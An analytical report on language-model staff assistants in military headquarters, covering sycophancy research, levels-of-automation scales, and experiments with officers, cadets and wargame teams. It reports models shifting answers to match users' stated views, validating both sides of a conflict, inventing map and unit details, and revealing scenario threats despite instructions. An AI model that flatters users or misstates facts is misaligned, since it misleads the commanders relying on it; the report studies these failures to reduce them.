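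If half of the officers accept a wrong answer shown on its own, a study would need roughly 170 officers, for about half a day each, to show that another format lowers this to 35%. A staff college has that many students. This estimate assumes that each officer sees one wrong case per format. The study would need fewer officers if those who accept wrong answers in one format also tend to accept them in the others, because each officer's responses are compared across formats.

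The researchers would also have to report how often officers accept correct advice, and they should not tell officers how often the assistant errs. With a third of the recommendations wrong, officers would grow warier than they are in service, where errors are rarer. The test would therefore compare the formats more reliably than it would predict the number of mistakes in a real headquarters.

If Drinkall's fear is right, officers will accept more wrong advice when it comes with a rationale than when it comes as a bare answer. If they do, and the evidence list lowers acceptance again, a command would have a reason to leave the model's rationale out of the commander's briefing and save it for the auditors. But if officers open the file equally rarely in every format, no way of presenting reasons will protect them, and the command would have to assign someone to open it.

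## Agreement with the commander's stated view

A language-model staff assistant receives the commander's view in its prompt and may shift its answer to match, whereas Patriot's label for a track did not depend on the operator's opinion. Agreement alone is not a fault, since a good adviser agrees with a commander who is right.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the reply moves toward that cue, and independent judgment suffers as a result. A correct reply can meet all three conditions. For example, an assistant may endorse a correct estimate only because the general favors it, which gives the general no new information.

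### What an adviser's agreement is worth

Suppose that a commander is 70% sure that an enemy column is a feint, and asks an adviser. An independent adviser agrees 90% of the time when the commander is right and 20% of the time when the commander is wrong. If this adviser agrees, the probability that the column is a feint rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.91.$$

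A deferential adviser agrees 95% of the time when the commander is right and 90% of the time when the commander is wrong. Agreement from this adviser leaves the probability at

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.71.$$

| | Independent adviser | Deferential adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How often the adviser agrees | 69% | 94% |
| Chance that the commander is right, if the adviser agrees | 91% | 71% |
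| Chance that the commander is right, if the adviser objects | 23% | 54% |

The deferential adviser can't improve any decision here. It rarely objects, and even when it does, the commander's view is still more likely right than wrong. A sensible commander therefore keeps that view every time and is right 70% of the time, as before. A commander who changes course whenever the independent adviser objects is right 87% of the time.

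Agreement from a deferential adviser feels the same as agreement from an independent one. A commander who mistakes a deferential adviser for an independent one will be 91% sure of a view when only 71% confidence is justified. If the commander asked three times and the adviser agreed each time, the commander would be more than 99% sure, when at most 73% would be justified.

A deferential adviser is also only about as accurate as the person asking. On a two-way question, this adviser gives the right answer 87% of the time to a commander who is right 90% of the time, and 36% of the time to one who is right 30% of the time. Brookings' *Breaking the AI Mirror* describes the same pattern in language models, whose accuracy fell markedly when users' suggestions were mostly wrong. An accuracy test that uses neutral questions will therefore overstate the accuracy of an assistant whose users include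 their own mistaken views in their questions.

### How training rewards agreement

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that, in Anthropic's rating data, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild preference among raters becomes a strong habit in the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on people's ratings.) In their idealized version, training changes the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

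$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $r$ is the reward that the raters' preferences imply, $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time before this training, and that agreeing replies earn one more unit of reward than corrections. With $\beta$ at 1, the model will agree 54% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 2, 76%.

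The effect is much weaker where the model already gives a firm answer whatever the user thinks. If it agrees with the user's mistake only 1% of the time beforehand, the same training raises this to about 3% or 7%. The model will therefore probably correct an officer who misstates the range of a well-known missile. It is more likely to agree with one who misjudges what an enemy general intends, because a small bias in the ratings can increase agreement most on questions the model could answer either way.

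The best-known example of a model agreeing too readily with users is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model. OpenAI described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted by Georgetown Law). Shapira and colleagues cite accounts that attribute such lapses to giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users like.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a rater's choice between two answers cannot show whether it rewarded quality or agreement. That may be true of ratings alone, but developers can also use other training signals. OpenAI has added one aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to *This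 Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models.

Later models seem less agreeable. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both clearly less sycophantic than GPT-4o (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, *Ask Don't Tell*, 2026). Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

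Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and none of these conversations concerned war. The figure also varied from 9% to 38% depending on the subject, so it can't simply be applied to a military headquarters. Questions about an enemy's intentions are more like questions about spirituality and relationships than trivia, because few of them have answers that anyone can look up.

### More confidence and no more accuracy

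In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how an agreeable chatbot affects a person's beliefs. They had 557 people play a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number game. Players saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

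| Sequences the chatbot showed | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Ones that broke the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Ones that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Its own choice, with no instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. A player who guessed "goes up by two" would see 8-10-12 and grow more certain. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise players warmly but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore does not seem to have held people back. The harm came from the choice of examples, all of which were true. An officer cannot discount this kind of selection as he could a compliment, because the contrary reports never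 appear.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can happen without any bias on the user's part. For example, suppose 100 analysts read the same first report, which makes a feint 70% likely. Seventy of them suggest a feint to an assistant and 30 suggest an attack, and each gets back a stream of reports typical of what they suggested. If the analysts assume the reports are a fair sample and reason perfectly from them, they will all become nearly certain but still be split 70 to 30. As a group, they will be no closer to the truth than before.

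The experiment was a five-minute game that paid $1.10, and the chatbot was the players' only source of evidence, but an analyst usually has others. Players in the random group were also the most likely to drop out before the final rating. The game also favored the effect because the obvious guess was narrower than the real rule, so every example that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. Intelligence questions are often similar, however. Most documents that fit a cargo of nuclear components also fit a cargo of ordinary industrial parts, so an analyst who asks only for evidence of nuclear components will find plenty.

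In March, Defense One reported on the Princeton study and found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how its AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings said, "Maybe that hasn't been put in place," and attributed this to the pace of deployment.

### Military warnings

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) was among the first papers to apply this research to armed forces. Jonathan Kwik, who studies the law of military AI at the Asser Institute, expects a sycophantic assistant to aggravate its user's existing biases in the short term. In an example from the institute's announcement of the paper, an officer who wants to hear that a target is clear of civilians may be told that it is, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. In the long term, Kwik expects the organization to trust the tool too much.

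The long-term harm is harder to detect because it comes from the usual way of building trust. Hawley wanted crews to learn from experience when to rely on their system, but users enjoy an agreeable assistant. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. If the Pentagon updates its assistants from operators' feedback within days, as Hegseth wants, it could repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o unless somebody also checks the answers that operators liked.

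Kwik proposes changing the models, training the people who use them, and adopting procedures for the cases that get past both. Developers can train models on text that challenges wrong assumptions and penalize them for agreeing with false ones. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement. Kwik considers the officers' training necessary because design can never fully deal with sycophancy.

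Technical research gives reasons to think this agreement is hard to eliminate. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that stops training on human ratings from adding sycophancy, but the model has already learned from plenty of polite, affirming human prose before that training begins. Developers also can't penalize agreement with a false belief unless they know it is false, which is easy in arithmetic but often impossible for an enemy's plans. And a staff assistant needs to know some of what the commander thinks, because a plan that disregards the commander's intent is useless.

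CSET's earlier *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* describes models that give in to users' expectations as one way commanders could be misinformed. It recommends leaving some questions, such as what an adversary intends, to human judgment. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, called sycophancy a "severe threat" on June 9, 2026, saying it could trap users in "information cocoons" and support choices they had already made. The newspaper expected the danger to grow as generative AI enters command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. As Liu describes it, the article gives no cases or measurements, so it is better evidence of official concern than of how Chinese systems behave.

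### Asking instead of telling

The wording of a prompt affects how much a model agrees with the user. Dubois and colleagues turned each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, into ten statements. Some were plain assertions, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the view to "the user". Half of the statements denied the claim instead of affirming it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every statement, and two of those models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

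Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy rose as the statements became more certain, from plain assertions to beliefs to convictions, and was higher when they were worded with "I" than with "the user". If this holds in a headquarters, the commanders most at risk are the experienced and decisive ones, who are used to stating a view and may be the least inclined to phrase it tentatively.

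Dubois and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. The best remedy was to have a separate model rewrite the statement as a question before the answering model saw it. Having one model do both steps worked less well, but better than telling it to reply "without being sycophantic". That instruction can also overcorrect, and an adviser that reliably opposes the commander is no more useful than one that reliably agrees. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models favor the user over another party. Telling them not to be sycophantic made almost no difference to a small Qwen model and turned GPT-4.1 against the user.

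Software on a military network could do the rewriting automatically, but the evidence for it has gaps. The prompts tested were synthetic single messages about hobbies, health and relationships, and none had a correct answer, so it is not known whether rewriting would make replies more accurate. Rewriting can also discard evidence along with opinion. For example, "I flew over the bridge this morning and I'm convinced it is intact" becomes "Is the bridge intact?", which omits the overflight.

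A question can also be loaded. "Is the ship carrying nuclear components?" names one possible cargo. An analyst would do better to ask what the manifest and the intercepts show about the cargo, and to mention the suspicion afterwards, if at all. TechTarget, advising business leaders, similarly contrasts "explain why divestment is correct" with a request to assess whether to retain, restructure, partner or divest.

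### Subordinates who defer to rank

Subordinates told commanders what they wanted to hear long before decision-support software existed, as the inflated body counts in Vietnam showed. In 1977, at Tenerife airport, the flight engineer of a KLM jumbo jet asked during the takeoff run whether another aircraft was still on the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior pilots, dismissed the question, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines later trained junior crew to speak up and captains to listen, so training can at least partly reduce deference among people.

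A language model has some advantages over a staff officer who defers to the commander. It has no career to protect, and it has access to the commander's opinion only if someone includes it in the text. A commander can open a new session that contains only the reports, whereas the staff will remember what was said at the morning briefing.

In other ways the model is worse. A commander who has worked with a major for a year knows whether the major ever objects, and can hear hesitation in a "yes, sir". The model's written agreement gives no such signs. A major who backed the intelligence chief's estimate in one office and the operations chief's opposite estimate in the next would soon be caught, because the two chiefs talk to each other. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* notes that models have validated both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on which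 side the user presented. Two staff officers who disagree could each bring fluent support from the same assistant to a meeting.

The model is therefore probably worse than a subordinate when the prompt contains the commander's view, and possibly better when it doesn't. Nobody appears to have measured this. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on sycophancy for not examining how people perceive it. The Princeton experiment and others have begun to study sycophancy's effect on users, but not on officers.

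### Measuring deference in models and officers

Part of the test can be run without officers. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates two properties that a single sycophancy score combines. A model is pressure-independent if its answer stays the same when somebody in authority asserts a view, and evidence-responsive if its answer changes when the evidence does. To measure both, a test office would write two versions of an intelligence file, one pointing to a feint and one to an attack. It would submit each version with no opinion attached, then with an opinion attributed to a captain, a colonel and a general in turn. A model that always answered "feint" would be pressure-independent but would still fail the test, because it would have ignored the evidence in the file.

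Comparing the model with subordinates does require officers. They would read old files, as in the test of written reasons, and write down their own view and how sure they are. Each would then get advice from one of four sources:

| | Adviser knows the officer's view | Adviser does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff assistant** | View included in the prompt | Reports only |
| **Subordinate** | Officer states the view first | Subordinate reads the file first |

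The subordinates should actually serve under the officers they advise, since a stranger risks little by disagreeing. Afterwards, the officers would state their final view and how sure they are. For each source of advice, the researchers would count how often it agreed with the officer when the officer was right and when the officer was wrong, the same two rates as in the calculation about the feint. The final answers would show whether officers give less weight to agreement from an adviser who always agrees.

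Distinguishing a source that agrees with 20% of wrong views from one that agrees with 40% takes about 80 wrong first views per source. If officers are wrong at first in three cases out of ten, that means about 270 cases per source, which would take roughly 90 officers with 12 cases each. The study would need a somewhat larger sample if some officers attract more deference than others, which seems likely. The comparison in the left-hand column would show whether the assistant defers more than a subordinate does. The comparison along the top row would show how much of the assistant's deference disappears when the commander's opinion is left out of the prompt.

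## Where a staff assistant sits on the levels-of-automation scales

An officer who keeps personal opinions out of the prompt can still delegate more work to the assistant than they intend. Engineers have used numbered scales since the 1970s to describe how a person and a machine divide a task, and air-defense researchers adopted them. A staff assistant is hard to place on these scales because its position can change with every message.

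### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale comes from work on remotely controlled submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator and a computer could share the control of a distant vehicle and its mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
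| 2 | Lists every possible action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it chooses to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

Missile Minder, which recommended a battery for each target, worked at level 4. Patriot is at level 5 in semi-automatic mode and level 6 in automatic mode. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds.

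The scale describes a decision and its execution but leaves out the work that comes before, such as finding an object and identifying it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. For example, a hospital computer could diagnose a patient by itself while a doctor chose the treatment without any help.

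Patriot's level of automation differs by stage. In semi-automatic mode, it is at level 5 for the decision to fire but much higher for analysis, because the computer classifies tracks without human approval.

### What the scales predicted

By 2014 researchers had run at least 18 experiments comparing two or more degrees of automation on the same task. A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level, covered a later stage, or both. The pooled results use a rank correlation, which would be +1 if every step up in automation improved performance and −1 if every step worsened it.

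While the automation worked, the average correlation was +0.51. When it failed and people had to do the job by hand, the correlation was −0.34. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Situation awareness also tended to decline (−0.29), and workload fell slightly, though in two experiments it rose sharply.

The trade-off was steepest in six experiments that compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action. There the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. People who still chose the action themselves were much better at taking over. The −0.90 is uncertain because at most four of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

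These results apply only partly to a staff assistant. The −0.34 and −0.90 figures cover failures in which the automation stopped altogether, as when a headquarters loses its connection to the model. They don't cover a fluent summary that contains a false claim. The pooled analysis counted accepting wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. Of 11 experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

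Most participants were students. The trade-off looked similar in the three experiments that used experts in realistic simulations, but three is too few to support a firm conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models built on stages of human information processing describe what operators do in complex workplaces. They largely agree with David Kaber, whose own experiments include several of the 18. Wickens, one of the trade-off model's authors, replied to Kaber in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

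### One conversation, four requests

Suppose a division has to cross a river, and its files hold 300 one-page reports on the area. A planning officer types four requests into the staff assistant. A search program picks 40 of the reports, and the model condenses them to one page. The original scale has no definitions for acquiring or analyzing information, so the table gives numbers only for the decision.

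| Request | Acquiring | Analyzing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize the reporting on the crossing sites" | High | High | 1 | None |
| "What are our options?" | High | High | 3 | None |
| "Which would you choose?" | High | High | 4 | None |
| "Draft the order" | High | High | 5 for the details | The assistant writes, the officer sends |

After the first request, the assistant has given the officer no options or recommendation, so the decision alone would be at level 1 of the ten-level scale, where the human works without help. But the officer has read one page out of 300. The search program selected the reports, and the model selected what to keep from them. If the summary doesn't mention the northern bridge, the officer will probably not consider crossing there, which is how Talbert's triage trap works. The analysis would be closest to level 8, because the assistant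 has made its selection and will describe what it left out only if asked. Even then, the description is also generated text and may be incomplete.

The second request is level 3, a selection of actions, though it resembles level 2, a full list. Missile Minder's designers could list every battery within range of a target, but nobody can list every way to cross a river. The model therefore always offers a selection, and a set of three options does not show how many others it could have given.

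The third request brings the conversation to level 4, the same level as Missile Minder's recommendation, although that recommendation came without a page of argument. The scale measures how much of the choice the computer makes, not the force of any argument presented for that choice.

The fourth request leaves decisions to the model even though the officer has already picked a plan. An order needs a start time, routes, boundaries between units and a sequence for the vehicles. The officer may have mentioned none of these, so the model fills them in and the officer approves them all with one signature. For those details, the conversation is at level 5. If the software could also send the order, the officer's approval would trigger it, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. An agent that sent the order after a minute unless someone objected would be at level 6.

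The officer could type all four requests in under ten minutes. The second request already moves from help with analysis to help with choosing an action, the boundary where the trade-off in the 18 experiments was steepest. The experimenters chose which kind of help each participant received, whereas the officer crossed that boundary by asking an ordinary question.

### Changing level without a switch

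A Patriot operator changes the level of automation by switching modes. Hawley and colleagues call this trading control, and following Sheridan, they say the main question is when to hand control to the computer and when to take it back. Even with a switch, people lose track of the mode, as the tactical director did before the F-18 shootdown.

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators, and had them rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Insufficient mode awareness, which means that an operator loses track of what the system is doing and cannot anticipate what it will do next, ranked fifth, at 4.3. The ranking reflects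 the soldiers' opinions about harm and does not show how often each problem occurs, but they did regard insufficient mode awareness as a real problem on a machine with two named modes.

A conversation with a language model has no named modes, so a few words can change the level of automation. A user who asks "What do the reports say about the northern bridge?" is requesting analysis, while one who asks "Is the northern bridge our best crossing?" is requesting a decision. The model can also change the level by ending a summary with a recommendation that nobody requested. Researchers on adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during a task, have long considered whether the person or the computer should make the change. According to Cummings and colleagues, designers considered triggers such as events in the task, a model of the operator's performance, or physiological signs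 of overload. In a chat, either side can trigger the change unintentionally through a choice of words.

Taking control back from a staff assistant is also harder. A Patriot operator who returns to semi-automatic mode regains the decision to fire on the next track, but an officer who asks for the raw reports after reading a recommendation will read them with that recommendation in mind. The summary and the recommendation stay in the context window and influence the model's later answers.

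The evidence that officers would miss these changes is indirect because it comes from Patriot, where missing a change of mode can lead to a missile launch. Some officers probably notice when they have asked for a recommendation. They seem less likely to notice that their first request, for a summary, already involves a high level of automated analysis, since it feels like asking a clerk to fetch something.

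### The Defense Science Board and the newer scales

Objections to the scales are older than language models. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed many military studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. The task force's co-chairs wrote that such scales focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also objected to the implication that a vehicle can work at one level for an entire mission. In a briefing, the board recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

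The board, which was writing mainly about unmanned vehicles, thought that the military underused autonomy. As an alternative to the scales, it proposed assigning each mental task to the person or the computer, and letting the assignment vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the user. That would suit the river crossing better than a single number. But the board expected designers to make these assignments, whereas the officer with the chatbot makes a new one with every message.

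People who build AI agents have gone back to numbered levels anyway. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice |
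| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only at risky or blocked steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch or shut it off |

Feng and colleagues' scheme is useful for agents that work alone for hours. An officer who tells an agent to keep the crossing plan current and to ask before anything goes to the brigades is an approver in this scheme. The dangers they list at that level are user disengagement and "meaningless approvals", problems that Patriot crews would recognize.

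However, the scheme does little to distinguish the four requests. The officer started every step, so the whole conversation stays at level 1, from the summary to the draft order. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help organizations rate the risks of their own agents, and it calls for stricter controls as the level rises. Based on level alone, the conversation would get the lightest controls. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns of over-reliance even at level 1.

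The compendium also presents several scales together, and they do not use terms the same way. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, "consultant" is level 2 and describes an AI that takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, as in the river conversation. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge. A commander who hears that a tool works at the "consultant" level would need to know which scale the speaker meant.

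### Whether the four-stage version was enough

One defense of the older work is that the four stages already cover everything in the river example, and that the only mistake was to reduce them to one number. There is good evidence for this. About twenty years ago, Cummings and colleagues applied the stages to military command. Their example of highly automated analysis was software agents that write summaries suited to the user's situation, an idea they took from the 2000 paper.

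They also described an early sign of the trouble it could cause. Military personnel matched missiles to missions using one of two displays. One listed the details with light filtering, and the other presented the same information as graphics, with an algorithm that narrowed the choices. Users said the detailed display overloaded them and the graphical one did not tell them enough to understand the problem fully. If a staff responds to the dangers of summaries by telling officers to read all 300 reports, the officers will be overloaded again.

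The defense is right that an engineer using the four-stage model could have predicted that an assistant with no say in the decision might still shape it through the analysis. Careless use of the model also has consequences, because rating only the decision stage makes an advisory tool look harmless, and Pentagon policy treats decision support separately from weapons.

The defense is weaker on what happens next, partly because the stages are defined as if information only moves forward, from reports to analysis to decision. In a conversation it also moves backward. If the officer writes "I prefer the northern bridge, so update the summary", the preferred decision becomes an input to the analysis, and a sycophantic model may play down the reported crack in the eastern span. A single sentence can also belong to two stages. "Only the northern bridge will bear tanks" is analysis, but for an armored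 division it also settles the decision.

The people who developed these ideas had good reason not to explore this. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that work for which no rule exists, such as planning and solving new problems, by definition belonged to human operators, and they quoted a 1997 judgment that automating it "remains rare". High automation of analysis then usually meant software that combined sensor readings by fixed rules. Sheridan, however, expected the boundary to move and drew supervisory control as a frontier advancing toward less predictable work.

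The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the 18 experiments compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, or the reverse, and the pooled analysis had no way to rank such pairs. A headquarters needs that comparison when it considers letting the assistant summarize but never recommend. This rule lowers the level of automation for the decision but leaves it as high as before for the analysis. It could be safer or more dangerous than having officers read the reports themselves and then see a recommendation.

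An experiment could test this with two groups of officers. One group would read only the assistant's one-page summary and then choose a crossing without a recommendation. The other would read the 40 reports and then see the assistant's recommendation. For both groups, the assistant would overlook the same report of a cracked span, and the researchers would count how many officers chose that bridge. They would need about 90 officers in each group to tell a 50% error rate from a 30% one. They would also have to report the time taken, because reading 40 pages takes well over an hour and saving that time is the main reason staffs want the assistant.

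## How trained people perform with an assistant

Only experiments with people, not an assistant's place on a scale of automation, can show how well officers will perform with it. The military experiments are few and small, but medical researchers have run larger trials with physicians, who also make serious decisions from incomplete written reports.

### Guarding a simulated site

The experiment closest to a staff assistant in use came from CAE, a military simulator company, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a sensitive site in a simulation. They directed a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle in response to intruders, attacks,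 hazards and false alarms. Each played a quiet scenario with five threats, one after another, and a busy one with fourteen, which could overlap. They played each scenario with and without the assistant, in varying order.

The assistant combined three OpenAI models. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start. Whenever the situation changed, another used the plan to suggest a next step, such as sending the guard to a lost civilian. The third answered typed questions. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

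| Busy scenario | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time before a threat was investigated | 73 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the simulation | 386 seconds | 312 seconds |

Participants sent someone to investigate about two fewer of the fourteen threats when they had the assistant. In the quiet scenario, they investigated nearly everything with or without it. Over both scenarios, they spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant and about 25% less time looking at the simulation than they did without it. They typed only about one substantive question per run, so most of their time on the assistant went to reading suggestions they had not asked for.

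The number of threats resolved probably stayed level because participants had only one unit of each kind, and each unit was committed to a threat until that threat was resolved. Investigating more threats would then have given them more information but no more capacity to respond. The extra investigations could still matter in a real attack, where an uninvestigated threat could be the serious one.

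Participants lost time to the assistant whether or not they took its advice, so this harm is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. Air-defense researchers would have recognized the problem, because Navy officers in the TADMUS program had already found text-heavy windows harder to use than graphic ones. A staff assistant makes the problem worse because nearly all its output is text.

Price and colleagues judged most of the suggestions credible, though they did not score them for accuracy. Some were made up. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map shows water. When a participant asked whether more armed units could go to a threat, it said yes, although there was only one unit. At other times it said it had no information about the layout, so participants could not predict whether it would invent an answer or say it lacked the information. It also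 revealed threats that had not happened yet, because the planning model had read the scenario file. The researchers had instructed it not to reveal them, and newer models followed that instruction more reliably. A headquarters would face the same weakness if it loaded restricted reporting into a shared assistant and relied on an instruction to keep that reporting from the wrong readers.

Ten novices are a small sample, and the task was simple enough that they may not have needed advice. The text display was crude, and the assistant could not suggest the nearest unit because it had no location data. But CAE had a commercial interest in a better result, which makes the disappointing one easier to believe.

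### Cadets and a one-word aid

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is much larger, with 236 cadets and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. It tested something closer to a radar label than to a staff assistant. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then received a suggested identification without reasons, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

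The main results are for the easier aircraft, where participants could check the answer against a guide, and include only advice they believed came from an AI.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
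| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets also changed their answers less often after advice of any kind. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 6.5% against 11.6% in their text but 14% against 23% in their tables. In both, the cadets switched roughly 40% less often.

The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice on it. The difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at spotting aircraft does not seem to explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's military and AI training helped the cadets, but they did not test the cause, and they surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets.

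The figure for rejecting correct advice looks too high. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice on easier aircraft. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Because the study defines following advice as changing one's answer, a cadet who was right at first, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected it. The advice was correct in about half of the 516 trials, and 229 of these count as rejections. If cadets were right at first as often as during practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of the trials with correct advice, and changed it in about 30.

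On that estimate, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time when they needed it. They may still be more prone to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 44% and 4%, so it gives much weaker support to the view that under-use is the greater danger.

The cadets also responded to claims about testing, switching nearly twice as often when the instructions described the source as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The descriptions did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the result does not show that the cadets could tell good advice from bad. An officer reading a staff assistant's answer can also judge it by its prose, which reads equally well whether or not anyone has tested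 the model on that kind of question.

### A wargame and a pilot study

In the Army War College game of July 18, 2025, officers on a course for Army headquarters staff planned for a Pacific scenario. The organizers first discouraged one team from using Donovan, because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but later allowed it. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, and even then one defended the plan by saying that the machine had approved it. The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

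Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea or number one sees. That is plausible, but the game was not an experiment, and they describe no comparable team that worked without Donovan. A team can anchor just as firmly on a confident colonel's draft. The players also found the flaw themselves, and only one is on record as deferring to the machine. The episode is still useful because it shows a group at work, while the experiments tested people one at a time.

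The Brazilian Air Force has compared a staff assistant with trained image analysts, but it has not yet let them use it. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built the assistant, which runs on a laptop without an internet connection and answers questions using the Air Force's manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts in images. Four analysts took a ten-question test with the manual open, and the assistant answered the same questions.

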